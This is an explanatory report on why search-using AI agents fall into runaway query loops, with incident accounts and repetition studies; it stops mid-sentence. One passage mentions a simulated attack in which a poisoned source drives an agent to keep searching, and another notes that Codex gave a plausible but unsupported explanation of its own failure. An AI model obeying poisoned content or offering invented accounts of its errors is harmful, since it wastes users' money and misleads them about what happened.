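# Tool-Use Loops in Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems: Why Models Keep Searching and How Developers Stop Them

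## How a language model comes to control a search tool

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that it did not learn in training. A program searches a collection of documents for relevant text, and the model uses that text to write its answer. Companies use RAG to get answers about private files, recent news and other subjects missing from the training data. In the first RAG systems, the program searched once and the model had no part in the search. In many newer ones, the model writes the queries, reads the results and can search again.

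Models with that freedom sometimes send the same query twice, reword it a dozen times, or keep collecting pages that no longer help. *Runaway querying* is the umbrella term for calls to a search tool, or any other tool, that continue long after they stop being useful, whatever the cause. The design of the original form of RAG made this impossible.

### One search, fixed in advance

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term. Their document collection was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned every passage into a vector (a list of numbers), a second network did the same for the user's question, and the program picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, 5 or 10 of them during training. A language model with 400 million parameters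 then read the question together with each passage. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The system multiplies the retriever's score for each passage by the probability that the language model gives to the answer after reading it, so a passage that matches the question well has more weight in the result. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this system gave the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model that answered from memory alone, which had 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6%.

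Nothing in that sum can trigger a second search. The user's question is the query, and the designer fixes the number of lookups, so the work per question is known in advance. But Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a single retrieval cannot recover from a bad first query. It also fails on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. For example, to find where a film's director was born, a system first has to find out who the director was.

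### From a fixed rule to the model's own choice

Designers first made systems search repeatedly by writing loops into the program. FLARE generates its answer sentence by sentence and retrieves new text whenever the model is unsure of the next sentence. IRCoT uses each new piece of the model's reasoning as the next query. In both, the designer wrote the rule for when to search again. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish these systems from what they call agentic RAG, where the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for, how often, and when to stop. Their distinction depends on who makes these decisions, regardless of how many searches the system runs.

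The second ingredient came from work on models that use tools. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) traces it through WebGPT, a model that searched the web through a text interface; Toolformer, which learned which outside programs to call and when; and ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as searches. The paper also describes the combined design formally. At each step *t*, the model reads its memory *M*<sub>t</sub> and picks one action: retrieve, reason, use a tool, or STOP. If it retrieves, the retrieved text goes into the memory, and the model picks again.

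This description lists STOP among the model's actions, so the model has to produce it just as it produces a query, and it can fail to. Mishra and colleagues also limit the number of steps, but working programs can lack such a limit.

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops or something stops it. Ordinary chatbots are now agents whenever they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. The instructions each company gives its model could explain part of this gap, so the researchers also swapped instructions among three OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched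 for 478 prompts instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169 instead of 140. Instructions therefore affect how often a model searches, but most of the tendency to search comes from the model itself.

### One turn of the cycle

The program around the model is the *harness*. It runs the model's tool calls, maintains the text that the model reads, and decides whether to call the model again. That text is the *context*, and its size is limited. A *run* is everything the agent does for one request. Within a run, a single cycle goes like this:

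1. The harness sends the model the context, which holds the instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example a search with a particular query.
3. The harness runs the call. The model cannot do this itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains, the model only emits the request.
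4. The harness adds the call to the context, followed by the *observation*, which is whatever the tool returned.
5. The harness sends the longer context to the model, and the cycle starts over.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The harness begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, including earlier tool calls, and the model has no other record of the run. When the context grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model then chooses its next step from the shortened history.

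A run usually continues until the model replies without requesting a tool. In an example from the documentation of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, an agent compares the weather in two cities inside a loop that opens with "while (true)", an instruction to repeat forever, and only such a reply ends the loop. Anthropic recommends the same basic loop, but its version also ends when a reply hits its length limit or the model refuses. An overfull context or a crash will also end a run eventually. But the basic loop does not count steps or compare a query with earlier ones, so the harness keeps running tool calls as long as the model produces valid ones.

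One exception is when Anthropic runs the web searches on its own servers, where its internal loop pauses the model at an iteration limit. The developer's program can then send the conversation back and let the model continue, so the limit ends the searching only if the program doesn't do this.

### A search for a report that does not exist

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the 2023 safety audit of the Ostrey Bridge. The bridge and everything in the table below are invented, and in this example no such audit took place.

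| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Ostrey Bridge safety audit 2023" | Five pages on tolls, closures and the bridge's opening |
| 2 | Search: "Ostrey Bridge safety audit 2023" | The same five pages |
| 3 | Search: "2023 safety audit report Ostrey Bridge" | Four of the same pages and a hotel listing |
| 4 | Search: "Ostrey Bridge inspection findings 2023 PDF" | The same five pages |
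| 5 | Search: "Ostrey council engineering staff 2023" | Ten new pages, no audit |
| 6 | Search: "suspension bridge cable corrosion studies" | Ten new pages, no audit |
| 7 | Start three sub-agents to find the audit | Nothing found, after nine searches each |
| 8 | Start three more sub-agents with the same task | Nothing found, after nine searches each |

Step 2 is an *exact repeat*, a call that has the same arguments as an earlier call in the run and returns the same observation. The definition includes the observation because repeating a call can be sensible when the answer may have changed. For example, the sample code in Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the documentation for a product that writes research reports, checks every ten seconds whether a report is finished. At step 2 nothing had changed, so the call gave the agent no new information.

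Steps 3 and 4 are *near-duplicate queries*, which reword an earlier request and return almost the same pages. Rewording a query once after a failed search is reasonable, so step 3 on its own is hard to fault, but each further rewording adds to the waste. The problem is common enough that developers write instructions against it. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, gives its main agent a prompt that forbids near-duplicate queries after an empty search. The agent should instead rethink the angle, split the question differently or switch tools.

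An agent that follows such advice too freely reaches steps 5 and 6, where its queries are *ever-new but useless*. Each query differs from all the earlier ones and returns new pages, so a program that looks for repeated words or results would not detect a problem. But the agent is still no closer to the audit. Detecting this requires comparing the pages with the user's question, which is much harder than comparing two strings.

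Steps 7 and 8 are *fan-out*, in which one call or agent leads to several more. A sub-agent is another agent with its own context, so it will probably repeat earlier queries unless the lead agent passes them on. The lead agent's record shows eight tool calls, but the system ran 60 searches, six by the lead agent and 54 by its sub-agents. Fan-out also occurred when Anthropic was building the research feature of its Claude assistant. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, and that vague instructions led sub-agents to run exactly the same searches. Fan-out can also be deliberate and useful. The prompt in *SearchSwarm* recommends running several sub-agents in parallel early on, while there is no clear evidence for any one hypothesis.

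A sensible agent would have stopped at about step 4 and told the user that it had found no such audit. No single search can prove that a document does not exist. Every empty result may mean either that the audit does not exist or that the query was poor, and the second possibility is always a reason to search again.

### Long searches that are not runaway

Sixty searches do not necessarily indicate failure. Google estimates that the April 2026 version of its Deep Research agent makes about 80 queries for a typical task, and that the more thorough version, Deep Research Max, makes up to about 160. The agent decides how much searching a task needs, within a limit of 60 minutes, and Google expects most tasks to finish within 20. Customers use it for market analysis and literature reviews, where each company or paper may need its own lookups. In a similar example from Anthropic, a single agent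 searching step by step failed to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, but a group of agents that divided up the work succeeded.

The right number of calls depends on the request. Anthropic gives its agents rules of thumb in their prompts: 3 to 10 calls for simple fact-finding and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. By that standard, 60 searches were far too many for the bridge agent, which was looking for one document, but 80 are normal for Google's agent. The two differ in whether their later searches still return information relevant to the answer.

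Even so, the length of a run gives some indication of whether its answer is right. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a team led by Tuo Zhao trained an open model to search and tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Runs that finished within 25 rounds of tool use were right 88% of the time, compared with 64% for runs of 25 to 50 rounds and under 30% for longer ones. Correct runs averaged about 43 rounds and wrong ones 92. The team treats a run past roughly 50 rounds as a sign that the search is stuck. That is a reasonable warning sign, but harder questions take more rounds and also lead to more wrong answers, so the figures do not show that the extra rounds did harm. A harness that stopped every run at 50 rounds would also have lost the correct answers that some longer runs reached.

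A larger step budget can also help the same agent. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) reports that its agent, SMTL, scored 48.6% on BrowseComp with a larger budget, taking about 151 steps on average. A rival agent, MiroThinker-v1.0-30B, scored 41.2% with 206 steps. Step counts are only a rough measure of tool use, though, because a step can include several tool calls. SMTL averages 3.5 calls per step, and if that holds at the larger budget, its 151 steps include more than 500 calls.

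The training records in *Rufus-Air* show that how often long runs succeed can change even within one model. Over the later part of training, the number of runs with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of those runs that ended in a correct answer rose from 24% to 43%.

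## Reported cases of runaway querying

Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system, which included the case of the 50 sub-agents, also describes early agents that searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, as in the invented bridge audit example. To find the causes, the developers simulated the agents with the same prompts and tools and watched them work step by step. Some agents kept searching after they had enough results. Others wrote queries so long and specific that few pages matched, or picked a tool that could not find the answer, such as web search for something that existed only in a company's Slack messages.

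Anthropic attributes the excess effort on simple questions to the agents' poor judgement of how much work a task needs, and the duplicated searches to vague instructions. In one case, a lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The main remedy was to rewrite the prompts, partly by adding rules on how much effort a task deserves. The account is first-hand and credible, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. But it does not give the number of searches or the cost for any of these failures, and it concerns early versions built on models that Anthropic has since replaced.

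### The same call, again and again

Outside developers have mostly reported a simpler failure, in which the model repeats an identical call. In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, one developer describes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, calling a tool, getting the response, and then making the same call with the same parameters over and over. The developer had given the model a set of tools and had also asked for structured output, an answer in a fixed format that a program can read. The loops were rare but reproducible, probably because the developer had set the model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. Switching off the model's reasoning seemed to make the loops rarer. These observations suggest possible causes but don't establish one.

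A loop in the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to reproduce. The developer who started the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reported that the model called a tool successfully, then kept calling it, in some cases for 37 hours. When run again a few minutes later, the same prompt finished within seconds. The developer's app made 83 calls to Gemini in one day and ran up a bill of more than £400, almost £5 per call. Google's support staff asked for the prompt and the code to try to reproduce the fault, but the developer had already moved the app to OpenAI's models.

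墨若, a user of the Alma app, reported in *If you use a web search, it seems to invoke the search* that Claude Opus 4.5 kept repeating the same two web searches. There were so many at once that the user's screen recorder could not capture them. The user was reaching the model through Google's Antigravity service, so the report doesn't establish whether the fault lay with the model, Antigravity or Alma.

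*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a fuller account of a loop from the customer's side. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project after a software glitch erased the earlier chats. The agent repeatedly reviewed the same data on a computer at home while Albergotti spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection. The account was set to buy $5 of credit whenever it ran out, with no limit on how often, and on some days it did so more than 20 times. Albergotti noticed the charges one Sunday in July. They came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave no refund.

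The only explanation is one that Codex, which had also written the agent's prompt, generated for Albergotti. It was that the agent had taken the prompt "too literally". The bill is solid evidence that something went wrong, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for a failure whether or not it is the real one, so Codex's explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

In other cases a limit in the harness ended the loop before a person noticed it. Future AGI's *Why Your AI Agent Gets Stuck in a Loop* retells a report from a user of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. The user's agent turned questions into database queries and kept running nearly identical ones until it reached the toolkit's cap on steps. *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop*, a post on an investor's blog, describes two tasks that failed on the same day, both after exactly 600 seconds.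 In at least one of them, the agent had entered a tool loop and the time limit stopped it, which kept the wasted work to ten minutes, far less than the 37 hours in the earlier case. Neither case is strong evidence of a cause, and Future AGI's account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells software for monitoring agents.

### When the agent loses its history

The best-established cause in any of these reports is a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic described it in an April 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after users complained that the agent had become worse. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that the model can see why it made each tool call. On March 26, Anthropic changed the harness to delete old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead,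 the harness deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug also made the harness resend text that the servers could have reused from a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The engineers took over a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug in internal tests. They fixed it on April 10, after it had affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't report that any session looped endlessly, so the case links lost history to repetition but not specifically to runaway searching.

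Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, have reported something similar. In 2026, siritch_369's post *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?* described sub-agents that kept summarising their own context without getting any further with the task. A reply on Cursor's forum attributed the loops to a lack of room in the sub-agent's context. Cursor summarises the context once it fills a certain percentage of what the model can read. The main agent in this case could read a million tokens (word fragments), but the sub-agent ran on a different model, Grok 4.5, with a smaller limit. Part of that limit was taken up by a file of standing instructions that Cursor sends with every request and can't shorten. This left so little room that even a small tool call could push the sub-agent over the threshold again and trigger another summary.

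That explanation fits the symptoms, but it was a hypothesis. The reply suggested running the sub-agents on the same model as the main agent to see whether the loop stopped. Another user in the thread had an agent that kept exploring and searching until the user stopped it by hand, after more than 100 million tokens. Cursor's support refused to credit the cost. In a separate bug report, *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a Cursor user asked the company to interrupt any agent that makes the same call more than three times in a row, and to add a safeguard for agents that start repeating themselves after Cursor has shortened their context.

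A single search can also overwhelm an agent. *Agent repeatedly runs broad searches causing massive context overflow* (2026), a user report filed in January about Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, describes a search for the word "Gmail" throughout a project's folders. The search returned more than 5,000 matches, many of them probably from logs and other files not worth reading. According to the user, the agent then tried to send all of them to the model at once, a total of 41 million tokens and many times what the model could read. The user said this happened fairly often. The waste came from the size of the search results, so a count of tool calls would have missed most of it.

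### The $47,000 loop

The most repeated story about runaway agents describes a larger incident than any of these. In it, four agents built with LangChain, another toolkit, were researching market data when two of them began asking each other for clarification. They continued for 11 days, and the bill came to $47,000. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes the account to an engineer named Teja Kusireddy and says it "isn't a hypothetical". freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop*, a tutorial on a popular teaching site, also presents it as fact.

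Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to GetOnStack's Medium post, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. The most careful summary, ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), points out that the post was also an advertisement. GetOnStack was developing a platform to protect other companies from this kind of failure and was recruiting customers for an early version. ZenML found no independent validation of the platform's claimed benefits.

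GetOnStack's weekly costs also don't add up to its $47,000 headline figure. It lists $127 for the first week, $891 for the second, $6,240 for the third and $18,400 for the fourth, when the team stopped the agents. The total is $25,658, a little over half of the headline figure. A fifth, more expensive week could account for the difference, but ZenML's summary puts the whole $47,000 within four weeks. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed republication of the post, gives the same total and the same figures for the first and last weeks.

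Retellings have added details. Anhaia notes that the Medium post mentioned only "four LangChain agents", while Tech Startups gave them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. In Anhaia's own version, the verifier asks the analyser to "please clarify section 3.2" in every cycle. A later article by Anhaia, *Why Your LangChain Agent Keeps Calling the Same Tool in a Loop*, adds a budget alert that went off two days too late. *Claude Code v2.1.172*, a page about an update that lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents, attaches the $47,000 figure to a different story, in which a financial services team used 23 sub-agents on a coding project and received an invoice for that amount three days later.

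The story has an identifiable origin, and such a loop is possible. But the only source for the amount is a company that was selling the remedy, and the company's own weekly figures don't support it, so the claim is best treated as unverified. Even if it is true, the agents were stuck in a conversation with each other, which makes it a case of runaway tool calls but not of runaway search.

### The $1.6 million weekend

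The second story is easier to discount. SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend* opens with a company whose AI service reviews contracts at $1.58 per document. On a Friday evening, an agent's request times out and the agent starts retrying. By Monday morning the service has processed that one document a thousand times, at a cost of about $1,580. The $1.6 million in the title is a projection, reached by multiplying that cost across a batch of a thousand contracts.

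The SD Times article names no company and gives no date, and most of the bill comes from multiplying by a thousand contracts. It reads as a hypothetical example supporting an argument for better spending controls, and without better evidence the $1.6 million weekend is best treated as one. But Zuplo's *API Cost Protection* cites the article and retells the story as one of two real incidents from early 2026. Zuplo sells software that limits how often customers can call a service. Its opening lines leave out the thousand contracts and attribute the $1.6 million bill to a single agent retrying a $1.58 call "over a thousand times", although a thousand such calls would cost only $1,580.

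### What the bills leave out

A surprising bill isn't proof of a loop, even when the bill is real. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, the head of a software company, spent $1,000 on a weekend of coding with Claude. Jenkins blamed the cost partly on agents that drifted from the task, but also on users who encourage them to keep exploring an idea. The article doesn't show an agent repeating itself. *Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (May 2026) complains that one research request used 56% of a usage allowance. Claude consulted 236 sources, with a lot of cross-checking, which may have been more research than the question deserved, but it finished the job and wasn't stuck in a loop.

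Even the well-documented cases are weak evidence of how often agents get stuck. People write to a forum when they have lost money or can't get their work done. An agent that repeats a search six times and then answers correctly rarely draws a complaint, so these reports probably omit minor waste and overrepresent expensive failures. Some possible failures may not have happened yet. For example, the security company Forcepoint has simulated an attack in which a poisoned source makes an agent search for more and more topics, but it told SC Media that it had not seen a real one (*Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*).

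Surveys of companies don't show how often agent sessions go wrong. *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (November 2026), from the consultancy Cognizant, covers managers of technology spending in the United States, Britain and India. It found that 97% of their organisations had had an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and that 36% had had one seriously affect a budget or operations. A company counts towards the 97% whether it had trouble with one session in a million or with half of them. The question also covers sessions like Jenkins's, where an agent simply cost more than its user expected. Calculating a failure rate requires the logs of ordinary runs, including those that nobody complained about.

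## How often agents repeat their queries

DeepResearchGym, a free search service for people who build research agents, keeps logs of this kind. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that the service received between June and December 2025 from 558 internet addresses in 25 countries. The service searches fixed collections of web pages, so an identical request should always repeat the earlier search exactly.

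The log contains the text and time of each query, but not the model that wrote it or the user's question. It also doesn't mark where one run ends and the next begins, so the researchers had to reconstruct the runs as *sessions*. For each address, a small neural network predicted whether a new query belonged to the same research task as an earlier one. A gap of more than ten minutes always started a new session. This produced 3.97 million sessions. Just under half contained a single query, and about 90% of the others had ten or fewer.

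### One change in three

The researchers then had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare each query with the one before it and classify the change as one of four types. The examples below come from the log.

| Type of change | Example | Share of changes | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower query | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22% | 23% |
| Broader query | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9% | 23% |
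| Different aspect of the topic | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37% | 7% |
| Repetition | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32% | 78% |

The overlap is the number of documents that both searches returned, divided by the number that at least one of them returned. Two lists of ten documents with nine in common would have an overlap of 82%, so a typical repetition returned almost nothing new. High overlap could therefore be a warning sign of a loop. Ning and colleagues count both identical and near-duplicate queries as repetitions and don't report the two separately. Their sample held about 113,000 sessions and 339,000 changes of query, which works out at roughly one repetition per session.

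Repetition was most common when the agent was looking for a fact. GPT-5 nano also sorted the sessions by purpose, and 89% of them were fact-seeking. In those sessions, 34% of the changes were repetitions, compared with 18% in sessions that called for comparison or analysis. The share in fact-seeking sessions rose to 42.68% by the ninth step. Only sessions that lasted that long could contribute to the later figure, and they may have been repetitive from the start, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that an agent repeats itself more the longer it searches.

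When an agent narrowed its query, 78% of the words it added had appeared in documents from earlier searches. When it repeated a query, the figure was only 21%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring rule, because the researchers scored a change as zero if it added no new words, and many repetitions add none. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that agents stop reading before they start repeating.

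### Reasons to doubt the 32%

The 32% figure probably leaves out the worst loops, because the researchers removed unusual bursts of repetition from the log before forming the sessions, and labelled only sessions of two to ten queries. The figure therefore applies to short, ordinary sessions and doesn't measure how common severe loops are.

The figure could also be too high because the method may mistake several agents at one address for a single agent. The addresses sent almost 26,000 requests each on average, so many probably ran several agents at once. Developers often give an agent the same question many times to train it or test how reliable it is. If two copies of an agent at one address searched for the same thing within ten minutes, the method could join their searches into one session and count the second copy's query as a repetition. The researchers inspected 100 sessions by hand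 and found nearly all of them coherent, but a session that combined two copies working on the same question would look coherent too.

The labels seem consistent, since a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with GPT-5 nano on 95% of 2,000 query pairs. But the log doesn't record whether any session ended in a correct answer. Some repetitions may have been useful checks or retries after a fault in the developer's program, so the 32% repetition rate doesn't show how often agents failed.

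### Long loops in small agents

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, ran the agents themselves, so they did not need to reconstruct sessions. Their dataset, the Agentic Search Queryset, came out in February 2026 and records every query, the documents it returned and the agent's written reasoning. It covers the agents Search-R1, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and AutoRefine, at 3 billion. Their developers built all three versions on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and trained them to search by rewarding good answers.

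The agents worked through about 205,000 questions from three collections. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one article, MS MARCO has mostly short factual questions, and Researchy Questions has open-ended ones. The smaller Search-R1 answered at least 90% of the questions in the first two collections without searching. On Researchy Questions it averaged 0.52 rounds of searching per question, but its longest run lasted 186 rounds. However, the dataset's summary table lists 4,900 search calls for those 96,000 questions, which would put the average nearer 0.05. The larger Search-R1 averaged more rounds on the same questions, 2.15, but its longest run was shorter, at 85. AutoRefine averaged 0.43 rounds but reached 77 on an MS MARCO question.

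The way the agents changed their queries suggests that many of the long runs were loops, though length alone doesn't prove this, even for a run of 186 rounds. Pezzuti and colleagues compared the exact text of each query with the earlier ones in the run. They recorded whether the agent had added words, removed words, repeated the previous query, gone back to an older one or made some other change. The agents tended to alternate between trying a substantially different query and returning to one they had already used. They added or removed words only in the early rounds, and began repeating the previous query in the third.

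In the invented search for the bridge audit, the agent would do this if it asked about the council's engineering staff and then sent its first query again. The DeepResearchGym labels would not show this repetition, because each label relates a query only to the one directly before it. An agent that alternated between two different queries forever would have a repetition rate of zero by that method.

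The agents went back to older queries less often on HotpotQA than on the other two collections. Their training had included HotpotQA questions, so the researchers suggest that agents return to old queries when the strategies they learned in training don't work. If so, small agents should loop most on the kinds of questions their developers didn't prepare them for.

Better search results had little effect on how the agents changed their queries. The researchers tested a simple keyword search, and then the same search with a neural network that reordered its top 1,000 results. The mix of query changes was almost identical. But the larger Search-R1 did search about a fifth less with the better ranking, averaging 1.36 rounds instead of 1.66 on HotpotQA and 1.13 instead of 1.42 on MS MARCO. The researchers did not test the better ranking on Researchy Questions, where the longest runs occurred,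 so these findings may not hold for extreme loops.

These models are very small by the standards of late 2026, and each search returned only three documents. Their longest runs show that a search agent can get badly stuck, but they are weak evidence of how often commercial agents do.

### Why people repeat exact queries more often

A preliminary analysis in the same paper seems to conflict with this. In sessions on Researchy Questions, people repeated an identical query 12% of the time, compared with only 5% for agents.

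The two findings are compatible because agents mostly reword their queries. Queries that an agent wrote for the same Researchy question had an average word overlap of 83%, even though few were identical. Agents therefore look less repetitive than people when only identical queries are counted, but very repetitive when rewordings are included, as in DeepResearchGym. The 5% is also an average over many short runs with little opportunity for repetition, so a few extremely long loops would barely affect it.

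People may also have better reasons to send the same query again. The paper uses a 2006 study of human searches to compare query changes, and that study counts a click for more results as resubmitting the query. Such a click shows the person new documents, so it isn't an exact repeat as defined earlier. The paper doesn't show how much of the 12% comes from these clicks.

Agents and people differ more clearly in when they stop searching. Dissatisfied people tend to give up after two or three rewordings. Ning and colleagues cite older studies of web search in which people averaged 1.7 queries per session and stopped after a single query 78% of the time. Agents' DeepResearchGym sessions averaged about 3.6 queries, and 48% had only one. These comparisons are rough because the people and the agents had different questions and used different search engines.

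*GISA* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking assistants, makes a fairer comparison by giving people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same tasks. The people averaged 3.5 queries and read 19 pages, while the model averaged 7.6 queries and read fewer than five pages. But the model's consecutive queries were less alike than the people's, so its extra searches were not mainly rewordings. The people seem to have got more out of each search by opening more of the results.

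### Larger and newer models

Recent open models rarely send nearly the same query twice in a row. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested six of them on 830 difficult questions. They counted a query as a repeat if it had at least 85% word overlap with the previous one.

| Model | Repeated queries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0% | 38.0% |
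| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.4% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.8% | 69.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.0% | 74.1% |

These rates are far below 32%, but the definition of a repeat is much stricter. The two Handi-Snacks queries in the earlier table would not count here, because they share only the product's name. The difference between the studies therefore reflects their methods as well as their models.

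The repetition rate for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, was initially 4.8%. This included retries the agent made after the harness rejected the format of its queries. When Liu and Zhu excluded the rejected calls, the rate fell to 1.5%. More than two thirds of the apparent repetition therefore came from the format mismatch, which can't be detected from a log of query texts alone.

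Models that repeated queries more often tended to answer fewer questions correctly, though six models are too few to establish much. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that repeated more were less likely to find a document containing the answer. This link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for general differences between the models. Repetition may therefore be a sign of a weaker model rather than the cause of its failures.

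An agent that rarely repeats its wording can still keep retrieving documents it has already seen. *ITER* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) examined 26,482 runs of the same Tongyi agent, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new to the run at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. More than half of the documents that the agent had opened came up again in a later search, often as the top result. The search engine had no record of the earlier queries and kept matching the reworded ones to the same pages.

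Vague questions do not seem to cause much extra repetition. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (October 2026) removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions. They gave both versions to Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller open agent called DR Tulu, and an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and sorted the query changes into the same four types as the DeepResearchGym study. With the vaguer questions, the agents jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their queries less. The share of repetitions changed little, and in most comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

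### Commercial models

The best figures for commercial models come from a controlled experiment in November 2026. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two open ones to look up simple facts such as the release years of books. They used a language model to judge whether consecutive queries about the same item were effectively the same search, and checked its judgements against those of three people. Of 5,577 pairs, 9% were repeats that differed only in word order, formatting or synonyms. For example, gpt-oss-120b followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". The open Qwen3-30B model repeated itself most, in 31% of pairs when it looked up the ages of Nobel laureates.

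When GPT-5 searched directly, 8% of its query pairs were the same search. The rate rose to 19% when one copy of GPT-5 handed each item to another copy, while the other models' rates changed little. The lead copy also sometimes assigned a task again as soon as it received the answer, and did so with up to 54% of tasks on one set of questions about economic growth. Across all four models, lead agents reassigned between 6% and 9% of the tasks that a sub-agent had already answered correctly. Counting repeated queries within each agent would miss these repeats, because a new sub-agent's searches look like first attempts.

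Each sub-agent could make at most two searches and three page visits per task, so the experiment could not produce a long loop. It shows that commercial models from 2025 repeat themselves even on easy questions, but not how long they would continue without a limit.

Records from ordinary use are harder to obtain. For their September 2026 study, which also tested how often models choose to search, Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The users had requested their own data from the companies and donated it. When the chatbots searched, Claude averaged 1.8 queries per prompt, DeepSeek 2.6, ChatGPT 3.1 and Grok 4.6, though some prompts led to many more than ten. Claude sent one query at a time and could read the results before writing the next, while the others often sent several at once. Queries in the same batch can overlap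 without any loop, because the model writes them all before it sees any results.

The chatbots' queries became more specific from one round to the next, with more exact dates, places and names. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots were refining their searches rather than repeating them. That is probably true of most conversations, but queries can become more specific on average even if some are repeated unchanged. The study gives no repetition rate, and DeepSeek's exports lacked the query text needed for part of the analysis. How often these four chatbots repeat a search in everyday use is therefore still unknown, although with two to five queries per prompt, most conversations are unlikely to contain a long loop.

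## Searching after more searching has stopped helping

An agent can waste searches without repeating any. *Over-search* is searching that uses resources without making the answer more likely to be right. It can be hundreds of calls or a single unnecessary lookup. To avoid it, an agent has to judge whether it has enough evidence, whether another query would add anything, and whether the question has an answer.

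An ordinary search tool does not settle any of this. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compile complete lists from many web pages, describes stopping as perhaps the most critical skill it tests, because nothing tells the agent when its list is complete. The agent looking for the Ostrey Bridge audit had a worse problem because the audit did not exist.

### The expected gain of another search

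Under a basic rule of decision theory, you make another observation only when its expected value exceeds its cost. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a legal team reviewing files. Reading one document costs £5 of an analyst's time, and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation, so the next document is worth reading if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being relevant.

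For a search agent, the rule is to search again if

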